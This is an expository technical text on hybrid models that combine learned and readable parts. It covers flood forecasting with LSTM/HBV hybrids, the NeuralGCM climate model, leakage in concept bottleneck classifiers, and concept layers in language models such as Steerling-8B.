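Measurements from outside the training conditions are scarce, since engineers normally train on all the data they have. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, addressed this by withholding large floods from training. For each of 531 US catchments, they estimated the five-year flood, a daily flow that the river exceeds in about one year out of five. They trained only on years when the flow stayed below that level and tested on years when it rose above it. A 365-day gap between training and test periods kept information about the test floods out of training. This left 9,489 years of records for training and 3,429 for testing.

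They compared a standalone LSTM, the sixteen-copy HBV hybrid described earlier (the version with two daily parameters), and an ordinary HBV fitted to each catchment separately. Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV.

These scores include many ordinary days, so the researchers also measured the percentage error at 17,580 flow peaks. The LSTM was slightly better for floods expected at least once every 25 years. For rarer floods, the LSTM and the hybrid performed about equally well, and the ranking changed with the random initial weights. All three models predicted the largest floods badly, with typical errors close to 60% for floods expected less than once in 50 years.

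The LSTM and the hybrid underestimated these floods for different reasons. The LSTM's prediction is a weighted sum of its hidden states h. Since these never exceed 1 in size, the predicted flow has a ceiling:

flow = b + Σ wⱼhⱼ ≤ b + Σ |wⱼ|

Training sets the constant b and the weights w, which together limit how high the LSTM's prediction can go, however much rain falls. Here the limit was 83.9 mm a day, and the highest flow the LSTM predicted was 78.9 mm a day. In the Pacific Northwest, seven of the ten catchments with the worst errors had floods above the limit.

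The hybrid has no such ceiling, because its stores can hold any amount of water and must eventually release what does not evaporate. It predicted higher peaks than the LSTM, and its errors were slightly lower in the most extreme cases. But this version of HBV has no direct path from rain to river. All the water passes through stores that release it gradually, which flattens sudden floods. The network could have compensated by changing the soil parameter β, but β reached the edge of its permitted range during heavy storms. The missing path probably also explains why the LSTM did better in dry regions, where intense rain runs straight off the land.

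In two Oregon catchments, the recorded rain during a flood was less than the water that flowed down the river. The gauges may have missed some of the rain, an error that a model that conserves water cannot correct. Alternatively, melting snow may have added water to the river that HBV's snow store failed to reproduce.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found no strong evidence of a significant difference between the LSTM and the hybrid. Their test probably favors the hybrid, because withholding large floods from training lowers the highest flow the LSTM can predict. A real forecaster would include those floods. Adding physics to the model removed one way of failing but introduced others. An engineer can at least identify the missing path by reading the equations, and add it.

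### A weather model with learned clouds

Climate scientists have to predict conditions that have never been recorded. Their main tool is the general circulation model, which divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of motion for air. Clouds and small-scale turbulence are finer than the grid can resolve, so modellers represent their average effect with approximate formulas, which they tune by hand against past observations.

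Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, replaced those formulas with a neural network. Their model, NeuralGCM, has the same form as the hybrid pendulum:

dX/dt = S(X) + D(column)

X is the state of the atmosphere, including winds, temperature, surface pressure, water vapour and cloud water. The solver S computes large-scale motion under gravity and the Earth's rotation. The learned part D takes in one vertical column of air at a time, together with the sunlight, sea temperature and sea ice there. It returns the rates at which clouds, radiation, rain and turbulence change X in that column. D uses the same weights for every column. The computer adds the outputs of S and D, moves X forward a short time step and repeats, usually updating D's output every half hour of simulated time.

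For forecasts of one to ten days, NeuralGCM was competitive with the best purely learned models. A version that produces many possible forecasts had lower errors than the leading European system for almost all variables up to 15 days ahead. GraphCast, a purely learned model, became a few percent less accurate when tested five years after its training data ended, while NeuralGCM showed no clear decline.

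NeuralGCM also simulated climate when given observed sea temperatures. In one simulated year it produced 83 tropical cyclones, compared with 86 in a reconstruction of the real weather. It needed far less computation than conventional models. In 24 hours, it simulated 70,000 days on a single specialised chip, while a very detailed physical model simulated 19 days on 13,824 processor cores.

Part of NeuralGCM is interpretable because its solver handles all the movement of water between columns, which lets researchers isolate the water that each column gains or loses locally. This amount is evaporation minus precipitation. The 2023 version could not separate the two, so it could predict the wrong rainfall even when the net amount was right. Google Research's *NeuralGCM harnesses AI to better simulate long-range global precipitation* describes how the team trained the learned part of a later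 version directly on satellite measurements of rain.

### Why accurate parts can fail together

Earlier hybrid climate models usually learned small-scale processes "offline". A network learned to predict the correct rates of change from each stored state of the atmosphere. Researchers then inserted it into a circulation model, where it could perform much worse than it had in testing.

An offline test gives the network a realistic state for every input and measures only the error it makes in a single step. In a coupled simulation, the network's output changes the state it receives at the next step, so small errors can accumulate. If a network warms the air by 0.001 degrees too much every half hour and nothing counteracts it, the error reaches 17.5 degrees after a year.

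Errors can also compound. If the network enlarges an existing error by 1% at each half-hour step, the error will be 1.6 times its original size after a day and about 1.7 million times after 30 days. Long before then, the simulated state will have left the range of the training data, and outside that range the network's output can be almost anything. Modellers use "drift" for a slow departure from a realistic climate and "instability" for a runaway error that ends the simulation. Kochkov and colleagues cite a hybrid model whose simulated atmosphere quickly dried out.

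Training the network and the solver together reduced the problem. The solver is differentiable, so gradient descent could adjust the network's weights to reduce errors in the coupled model's simulated weather after hundreds of steps. The training simulations started at 6 hours and lengthened to as much as 5 days, which exposed the network to some of the states that its own errors create.

A few days of simulation cannot reveal every error that takes years to develop. Of 37 two-year simulations, 35 finished without instability, compared with only 22 of 37 simulations lasting 40 years. Kochkov and colleagues analysed those 22, which followed the observed warming trend and had smaller temperature errors in the lower atmosphere than 22 conventional models. These results are impressive, but they exclude the 15 runs that failed.

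Later users have added a constraint to keep the model stable. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) describes runs that hold the global average surface pressure fixed. That pressure depends almost entirely on the weight of the atmosphere, so fixing it effectively stops the simulation from gaining or losing air. The solver's equations alone did not guarantee this, because the learned part could change the pressure.

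### Raising the temperature of the sea

A standard test of a climate model is to warm the whole sea surface by the same amount and see how the atmosphere responds. Kochkov and colleagues ran this test on NeuralGCM with warming of 1, 2 and 4 degrees. At 1 and 2 degrees, its response was broadly similar to that of a conventional model, although some tropical winds changed in the opposite direction. At 4 degrees, the response had a very different pattern, which the researchers judged unrealistic, and only four of the eight simulations lasted the full 34 years. The temperature also drifted at every level of warming, by about a quarter of a degree over 34 years in the mildest case.

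The solver may still have helped with moderate warming. In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, Zhang and Merlis (2025) warmed the sea by 2 degrees in NeuralGCM, two purely learned models, and a conventional physical model used as the reference. Land should warm more than the sea, because dry ground and moist air respond differently. NeuralGCM reproduced this extra warming, but one learned model underestimated it and the other cooled some land areas. NeuralGCM also matched the reference in the upper tropical atmosphere, where the learned models warmed too little. Zhang and Merlis suggest that the solver explains these better results, but note that NeuralGCM was also trained differently from the learned models.

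The solver helped less with rainfall. Global rainfall rose by roughly 3% per degree in all the models, including those without a solver. A network can apparently learn this response from the links between warmth, humidity and rain in today's weather. But the agreement partly hides errors that cancel out. In the tropics, heavy rain starts only once the air holds enough water vapour, and this threshold should rise as the climate warms. In some of the learned models, the threshold rose too little, which increased total rainfall, but rain from the wettest air also rose too little, which reduced the total.

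NeuralGCM's clearest error was that it cooled the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, far too much. The real stratosphere cools mainly because carbon dioxide is rising, and a warmer sea has little effect on it. But NeuralGCM has no input for greenhouse gases. In its training data, the sea warmed as carbon dioxide rose, so the network may have learned to cool the stratosphere in response to a warmer sea. Zhang and Merlis did not test this explanation. If it is right, NeuralGCM made the same mistake as the glucose models, whose data came from people who took insulin and ate carbohydrates at about the same time.

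### Newer results on warmer climates

Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) repeated the warming test more thoroughly in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. They point out that earlier studies relied on single simulations, where chance weather variations can obscure the response. They ran three 36-year simulations each for 2 and 4 degrees of warming, and 20 one-year simulations for each level from 1 to 4 degrees. They treat 3 and 4 degrees as outside the training conditions because sea temperatures in most regions rarely vary by more than 2 degrees from year to year.

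Global temperature and rainfall, and the main winds in the lower atmosphere, responded much as they do in conventional models, but warming at upper levels and the circulation of the stratosphere still differed. These results are more encouraging than the original result for 4 degrees, but Chen and colleagues used a newer version of NeuralGCM, fixed the average surface pressure and averaged several runs. Any of these changes could account for the improvement.

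Another group replaced only the treatment of clouds and convection (the rising of warm, moist air) in a conventional climate model, using a neural network trained only on the present climate. *A decadal hybrid GCM simulation using deep-learning-based cloud and convection parameterization* (2026) reports a stable ten-year simulation of a warm climate with realistic continents. Earlier attempts of this kind had difficulty with real geography and with warming.

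The choice of inputs can also reduce the need to extrapolate. Air can hold 6–7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so 4 degrees adds roughly 26–31%. This can push absolute humidity beyond the range of the training data. Relative humidity, the fraction of the maximum that the air holds, changes much less. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025) therefore compares the two as inputs in warmer climates and also examines a network trained on data from a warmer climate.

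Training on several climates can work even without a solver. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) describes a purely learned model trained on simulations with different carbon dioxide levels. The model accurately reproduced the patterns of warming and rainfall, including at levels absent from its training data. But the simulations came from a conventional physical model, so the learned model inherits that model's errors.

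Scientists have no observations of a world with a sea surface 4 degrees warmer to compare with any of these results. They can check a hybrid against well-understood physics, such as the stronger warming of land, and against conventional models. But conventional models also use approximate cloud formulas tuned to the past, and they disagree about how clouds respond to warming. Kochkov and colleagues think NeuralGCM will probably need training data from simulated warmer climates, as well as physical equations for processes such as radiation. To project future climate, it would also have to include greenhouse gases and run together with models of the ocean and land.

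## Image classifiers forced to predict through named concepts

An image classifier can learn to predict named concepts, such as a black wing or a hooked beak, and then use them to predict a bird's species. Such a classifier is the closest counterpart to a hybrid model outside physics. No one has equations for identifying a species from a photograph, so named concepts take the place of the hybrid model's physical part. As with the physical part, a concept may keep its name but come to represent something else.

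### Concepts first, then the label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its current name. One network, g, looks at an image x and returns a score for each concept. A second network, f, receives only those scores and predicts the label:

label = f(g(x))

The layer of scores is the bottleneck. Training requires images on which people have marked both the concepts and the label, and it can proceed in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the concepts people marked and g learns separately to predict them. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimise

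Loss = error in the label + λ · (total error in the concepts)

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. They also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts.

| Training | Typical error in the knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
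| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knees and reduced it slightly on the birds. It predicted about 97% of the bird concepts correctly, compared with 91% for probes fitted to an ordinary network. Predicting through concepts also reduced errors when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds in this test, and the joint model misidentified 48%.

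The main attraction is that a user can correct a concept. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change the concept's score, and f recomputes the grade. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ set to 0.01, which gave the concepts little weight, replacing the predicted scores with the true values made the grades slightly less accurate.

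### How a score of 0.7 can mean "dog"

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs, and its only concept is fur. Both animals have fur, so the concept is no help, and an honest model would score every image near 1 and guess the label. Joint training can find something better. If g gives cats 0.9 and dogs 0.7, both scores still round to "has fur", so the concept looks perfectly accurate. The second network only has to check which side of 0.8 the score falls on:

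probability of cat = 1 / (1 + e^(−50(score − 0.8)))

This is 0.993 for a cat and 0.007 for a dog. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the score carries information beyond what its name describes. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez) gives a similar example in which the label depends on whether fur or tail has the higher score.

The usual loss for a yes-or-no question is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. With equal numbers of cats and dogs and λ = 1, a model that doesn't leak and scores all fur at 0.99 has a concept loss of 0.01 and a label loss of 0.69, for a total of 0.70. The leaking model has a higher concept loss, 0.23, but a label loss of only 0.01. Its total is 0.24, so minimizing the total loss favors leaking. Raising λ to 10 would rule out this code but not one with scores closer together. Scores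 of 0.99 and 0.98, with the 50 in the formula raised to 1,000 and the dividing line moved to 0.985, give a total of 0.16, compared with 0.79 for the model that doesn't leak.

Suppose the model correctly classifies a dog with a fur score of 0.7. A user sees that the animal has fur and sets the score to 1. The formula now gives a probability of 0.99995 that the animal is a cat, even though the user's correction was accurate.

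The fur score makes up for missing concepts much as the frictionless pendulum's frequency made up for missing friction.

### Experiments that exposed the leak

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained classifiers on the knee x-rays with one concept at a time. A single concept predicts the grade poorly, and using its true value gave typical errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, although all their information passed through one score. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 with the true value and 0.44 with the learned score, close to the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten concepts. Independent training, which fits f without using g's scores, gave errors of 0.58 to 0.79, as expected when the score carries only information about the concept.

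Sequential training did not leak noticeably in this test, but it can leak, even though g finishes training before the label is used. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this on images of handwritten digits that contained no 4s or 5s. The task was to classify each digit as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so f should have done no better than 50%, but it reached 69%. The score for "is a 4" reflects how closely an image resembles a 4, which varies with the shape of the digit, so the scores carry information about the images even when the concepts are irrelevant.

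In another test, the label was positive if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The true signs of two quantities determine the label when they agree, but both labels are equally likely when they differ. The two signs differ in half the positive cases and half the negative ones, so a quarter of positive-negative pairs are tied. Ties count as half, so the best possible AUC from the two signs is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 by encoding the third quantity in the scores for the other two.

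### Measuring what the scores carry

Recent measures of leakage compare learned scores with true concept values. Concept–task leakage is the extra information that a score carries about the label, averaged over the concepts:

leakage = I(score; label) − I(true concept; label)

Here, *I* denotes mutual information. In the fur example, the true concept carries no information about the label, while the score carries one bit. A companion measure does the same for pairs of concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a measure that doesn't require estimating mutual information. This measure adds concepts one by one, from least to most relevant, and records how much better the learned scores predict the label than the true values do.

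Estimating information from a limited number of images is hard. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their leakage measure depended on the classifier used to compute it. They tested the measure mainly on synthetic data.

A low leakage value can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concept–task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a design that replaces each concept's score with a long list of numbers, and 0.002 for an "energy-based" design, each from a single training run. The energy-based model's value is so low because the model predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

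### Rounding the scores

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f, so that 0.7 and 0.9 both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts had no bearing on the label. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores but fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as expected from guessing.

Rounding limits each concept to a yes-or-no answer, which holds at most one bit, and the fur concept already uses that bit to record whether there is fur. Physical parameters can't be rounded this way, because a density or a frequency has to be a real number. Many concepts together can still carry a lot of extra information, though. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough to number 200 species, so a jointly trained network with 112 concepts could, in principle, encode the species by getting a few of them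 wrong. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digit images than they had expected. Rounding therefore needs to be combined with independent training, in which such a code would not lower g's training loss.

The price is accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured it by deleting concepts from two collections of photographs, the birds and a set of 50 kinds of animal. The table gives the percentage of correct labels:

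| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded concepts only | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Rounded concepts and 20 unnamed units | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| True concepts, without the image | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

With complete lists, rounded concepts match an ordinary network. With short lists they fall 17 to 24 points behind.

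### Unnamed units beside the concepts

The second row of the table shows the usual way to win back the accuracy. The designer adds a residual channel, a set of units r(x) that nobody has named, and the second network receives both:

label = f(concepts, r(x))

Like the hybrid model, this one combines a readable part, the concepts, with a learned part, r, and it has the same ambiguity. Since r is computed from the whole image, it can encode the label by itself, and f can then predict just as accurately without using the concepts. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a user could not cleanly correct one concept in such a model, because r might also encode that concept.

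Someone who knew all nine concepts perfectly, and nothing else, would correctly name 76.2% of the animals in the table. The model with unnamed units correctly names 91.8%, so it relies on those units for at least 15.6% of the photographs. The true figure may be much higher, because the unnamed units can also duplicate information that the concepts already provide.

A direct measurement requires switching the channel off. Havasi and colleagues made their unnamed units yes-or-no as well, and trained a small extra network to guess them from the named concepts, so that a user can predict with the channel or without it. They also defined a completeness score:

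completeness = I(label; concepts) / I(label; concepts and image)

In the task with three signs and one missing, the two known signs determine the answer in half the cases. They provide half a bit of the one bit needed, so the completeness is 0.5. This score describes the list of concepts, so it can be high even when a particular network hardly uses them.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model's predictions depend on the unnamed units. They replace those units' values with typical ones from the training set, which carry no information about the image being classified, and count how often the predicted label stays the same. They call this share the Sidechannel Independence Score. It is easy to estimate, since the inequality they use shows that 1,000 test images are enough to measure it to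 within 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence (the paper misstates this as 2 points).

Models trained only for accuracy scored low. Some relied on the channel even in a task where the concepts were the digits in two images and the label was their sum, which made the channel unnecessary. This resembles the reacting chemicals example, where the equations were complete but the unrestrained network still replaced part of them.

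Sometimes the channel makes up for a second network, f, that is too simple. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A weighted sum of the two concepts cannot express this rule, so a model whose f is a weighted sum needs an unnamed unit for "the first but not the second" and another for the reverse. The prediction then depends on the channel even though the list of concepts is complete. In the digit task, these models were either accurate and wholly dependent on the channel or independent of it and very inaccurate. An engineer who finds that a model relies heavily on its residual channel should therefore try a more flexible f before looking for missing concepts.

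### Whether a correction still works

In the test with 22 bird concepts, Marcou and colleagues enlarged the channel from 20 units to 500. After ordinary training, the classifier's accuracy barely changed however many concepts they corrected. The concept scores were about as accurate as before, so a user could not have told from them that correcting them had almost no effect.

The remedy is to practise corrections during training. The loss gains another term:

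error in the label when f receives the true concepts together with r(x)

With this term, the 500-unit model responded to corrections about as well as the 20-unit one, which passed 90% once every concept was right. Marcou and colleagues also let a correction change the unnamed units. Their model treats all the scores, before rounding, as jointly bell-curved, with covariances that the network predicts for each image. For a single concept c and a single unnamed unit r, the update is

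new r = r + (covariance of c and r / variance of c) × (corrected c − c)

If the covariance is 0.6 and the variance is 1, raising c by 3 raises r by 1.8. Correcting wing colour can therefore shift an unnamed unit that has learned something related. The correction has little effect on that unit if the network predicts a covariance near zero for the image, which it may do even when wing colour and the unit vary together across the collection.

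*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses results like these to argue that some leakage is benign. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses no other information will be too inaccurate to be useful. With 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed units, a model trained with corrections identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck. Its concept scores were about equally good, with an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939. The paper also compares the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five, while two independent bottlenecks with different starting weights shared 4.5. Without training on corrections, the overlap was 2.0.

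This is good evidence that the model uses its concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the prediction, because five large weights can matter less than 500 small ones combined. The 25.7-point gain in accuracy presumably comes through the unnamed units. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still depend heavily on its channel.

The bird results also overstate the benefit of correcting concepts. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the bird data by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them, and later studies have done the same. Correcting a concept therefore supplies a fact about the species that the photograph may not show. The 22 true concepts identify 84.9% of the birds without any photograph, as the last row of the table shows. The knee concepts describe individual x-rays, so the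 improvement from two corrections there is more convincing.

Another experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga shows that a model can use a user's corrections well even when its own concept predictions are poor. The experiment trained an otherwise ordinary network with corrections to 22 chosen units, without any loss term for matching those units to the concepts. The network still learned to respond to corrections, but the units had an AUC of only 0.81 when read as concept scores.

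### The same remedies as in physics

Several of these methods resemble methods for hybrid models. Debot and Marra turn their score into a penalty on the difference between predictions made with and without the channel. Takeishi and Kalousis compare a hybrid with a reduced model in the same way, but use a squared difference instead of a distance between probabilities. On a task of judging from a photograph whether a celebrity is young, the penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. As in physics, the penalty does not distinguish a channel that duplicates the concepts from one that supplies something they lack, and with the nine animal concepts it would lower accuracy.

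*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of keeping the channel separate from the concepts. One penalises the squared covariance between them, which is the orthogonality condition from the physics methods in another notation, and it brings the same bias. Suppose the evidence for a species is c + m, where c is a named concept and m is a missing one, and m equals 0.5c plus an unrelated part u. A channel that may not correlate with c can hold only u, so the weight on c becomes 1.5 instead of 1. When a user corrects c, the evidence then changes by 1.5 times as much as it should.

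The condition is weaker here, in one respect, than it was for a sum of physical and learned parts. If r is 0 whenever a concept is absent, and +1 or −1 with equal chance when it is present, the covariance is zero. But r² reveals the concept exactly, and a flexible f can compute r². Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage of this general kind after decorrelating their concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore also tried penalising mutual information, which is zero only if the two are independent but has to be estimated during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) instead applies an information penalty inside the bottleneck, so that each score keeps only information about its own concept.

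The two kinds of model differ most in what the designer fixes. A pendulum's equation fixes how ω₀ affects the motion, and the data determine its value. In a concept bottleneck, human annotations largely determine the value of "black wing", and training determines how that value affects the prediction. A hybrid therefore tends to fail because a parameter has the wrong value, while in a classifier with a residual channel, a concept score can be correct but have no effect on the prediction. Checking concept scores against annotations, the equivalent of measuring the pendulum's rod to check ω₀, does not detect the second fault.

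Training a classifier with corrections is similar to training the glucose models to rank three amounts of carbohydrate, but the glucose rankings concerned what would happen to a patient. Koh and colleagues stress that correcting a concept changes only a number inside the model. A classifier may reasonably use swelling to predict arthritis, and correcting a wrong swelling score may improve the predicted grade, but reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis. No equation gives how much the grade should change when the swelling score changes, so the model's response can only be checked against more annotated x-rays.

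## Language models built with readable parts

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it may choose among about 100,000 tokens, compared with 200 species for the bird classifiers, and no list of named concepts covers everything that affects the choice. Some developers have therefore added unnamed units alongside the named concepts, as with the classifiers. Others don't name concepts in advance and instead simplify the network's connections.

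Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each position in the text, a transformer computes a list of several thousand numbers, h, called the hidden state. The output layer holds a list of weights W_y for every token y, and scores the token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

score of y = h · W_y

Tokens with higher scores are more probable. In an ordinary model, the numbers in h have no names.

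### A concept layer in Llama 3

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) put a layer of units, each named for a concept, just before the output layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The concepts were the categories of four text collections, so each model had between 2 and 14 of them. A second layer of unnamed units supplied everything else the model needed to write sentences.

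As in the image classifiers, the unnamed units could make the named ones unnecessary. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the category from the unnamed layer, while training that layer to make the classifier's predictions uninformative. A linear classifier suits this design because the output layer applied to the unnamed units is also linear.

To test the named units, the researchers set one of them to 100 and the others to 0, had the model generate text without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text matched the chosen category. The table compares models trained with and without the adversary, the classifier that predicts categories.

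| Text collection | Categories | Category recognised, with / without adversary | Text follows the chosen unit, with / without adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 96.4% / 96.8% | 82% / 57% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 98.6% / 98.3% | 95% / 69% |
| News | 4 | 94.4% / 94.2% | 85% / 52% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 99.2% / 99.3% | 76% / 21% |

The named units recognised the categories equally well with and without the adversary, but had much less influence on the text without it. As with the bird classifier that had 500 unnamed units, checking the concept scores against labels would not have revealed the problem. Setting a unit to 100 shows only that it can control the text, not how much it contributes at its usual values.

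Sun and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder for another language model to predict. For Yelp reviews, perplexity was 13.0 with the concept layer and 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned Llama. For encyclopedia entries, the concept model did slightly better, with 37.6 against 41.5. They consider such differences small because disfluent text can reach a perplexity of around 500.

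The same paper describes text classifiers with 208 to 476 concepts, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews. ChatGPT suggested concepts for each category, and a program scored every text by its similarity in meaning to each concept. A correction step then set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belonged to a category other than the concept's own. This raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average, to roughly the level of an ordinary classifier.

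The correction also builds the correct category into the concept labels. A positive review that complains about the price gets a zero for "overpriced", because ChatGPT suggested that concept for negative reviews. After such a correction, meaningless names sorted by category would probably work nearly as well. Shuffling the names within each category would test this, much as the absurd river model tested the hybrids. But Sun and colleagues compared their method's accuracy only with that of an ordinary classifier, their own method without the correction, and a method in which a language model labels the concepts.

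Crowd workers checked the names by rating how well each concept described the texts that activated it most. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for the method that used a language model. For film reviews, both methods scored 3.47. These ratings may be too high, because the correction ensures that a negative concept's strongest examples are mostly negative reviews, and many negative names would seem to fit them.

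The researchers got more specific evidence by switching off the concept "overpriced". This changed the model's classification of 2,726 Yelp reviews from negative to positive, and another language model judged that 79% of those reviews did complain about high prices. To interpret the 79%, we would also need to know how many of the reviews still classified as negative
 complain about high prices, as a share of that group.

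### What Steerling-8B names and what it leaves unnamed

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has used far more concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model with 8 billion parameters, which the company trained from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens. It fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, instead of always predicting the next one. As Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains, the model splits its hidden state into three parts:

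h = k + u + ε

Each concept has a vector of 4,096 numbers. The part k is a weighted sum of the vectors of named concepts, and people can look up these concepts in a list of 33,732. The part u is a weighted sum of the vectors of 101,196 concepts that the model discovered during training, and ε is a residual. For each token, the finished model uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 discovered ones.

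The output layer is linear, so each token's score splits in the same way:

score of y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

A user can also list each concept's contribution. In an example from the technical report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. For part of the answer, the concept "Risk and Danger" contributed 0.017 to the scores and "Investing and Capital Markets" contributed 0.011.

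To measure the concepts' overall share, Guide Labs takes the size of each of the three terms, ignoring its sign, and divides the first two by the total:

share = (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y|) / (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

The concepts' share averaged 87.6%, leaving 12.4% for the residual. The concepts' share combines named and discovered concepts, so a model that relied entirely on discovered ones could score 100%. It can also understate the residual's effect when contributions partly cancel. If the named concepts contribute +5, the discovered ones −4 and the residual +1, the concepts' share is 90%, but the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

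### A split that always adds up

Guide Labs calculates the residual as ε = h − k − u, so k, u and ε add up to h whatever k and u are. For the same reason, a hybrid model can fit perfectly with any value of its physical parameter.

If one replaced all the concept vectors in the finished model with random numbers, the three parts would still add up exactly to h, and the model would write the same text because the output layer would still receive h. Guide Labs emphasises that its attribution to concepts is exact, but any other way of splitting h would be equally exact.

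Training therefore has to give the split its meaning. Guide Labs trains the model to recognise labelled concepts and randomly drops some of the residual so that the model can't depend on it too much. It also trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what the named ones don't capture, and penalises covariance between the two, as some designers of image classifiers do. These measures probably make the hidden states easier to express as sums of concepts than those of an ordinary model. A direct test would be to remove the residual from the finished model and see how much worse it writes.

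An earlier version had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) reported that this version performed almost as well as an ordinary model and called interpretability a "fixed tax". In the later technical report, however, removing the residual from a model of about 1.5 billion parameters cut accuracy from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible of four endings and guessing would score 25%. Guide Labs kept the residual because of this loss.

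A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* argues that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post offers no experiment, but the arithmetic above shows that the exact split cannot establish whether the concepts have such an effect.

### Who checked the names

A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, wrote most of the concept names. It first tagged 44 million short passages with words and phrases. A program grouped the 14 million different tags into clusters, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. Mistral then named the remaining clusters. Guide Labs trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus. A language model rated the relevance of the smaller model's labels at 2.94 out of 5 on average, using passages the smaller model had not been trained on.

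People checked a sample of the names. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the names, and tried to name each concept themselves. They judged 55% of the lists they saw to form a recognisable concept and 17% to be incoherent. For 34 concepts, annotators then rated several possible names without knowing where each came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
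|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The last two rows serve as a control, because they show that the annotators did not accept every plausible name. But the word lists came from the labelled passages, so the study supports the concept library but cannot show that Steerling uses a concept as its name suggests.

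Guide Labs evaluates the model itself on four measures: how well it recognises labelled concepts, how much the named and discovered concepts overlap, how much the concepts contribute to token scores, and whether each concept's vector favours tokens that fit its name. Only the last measure depends on the names. If someone shuffled them after the labelling, training and the first three measures would not change. A language model rated how well the tokens fit the names, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

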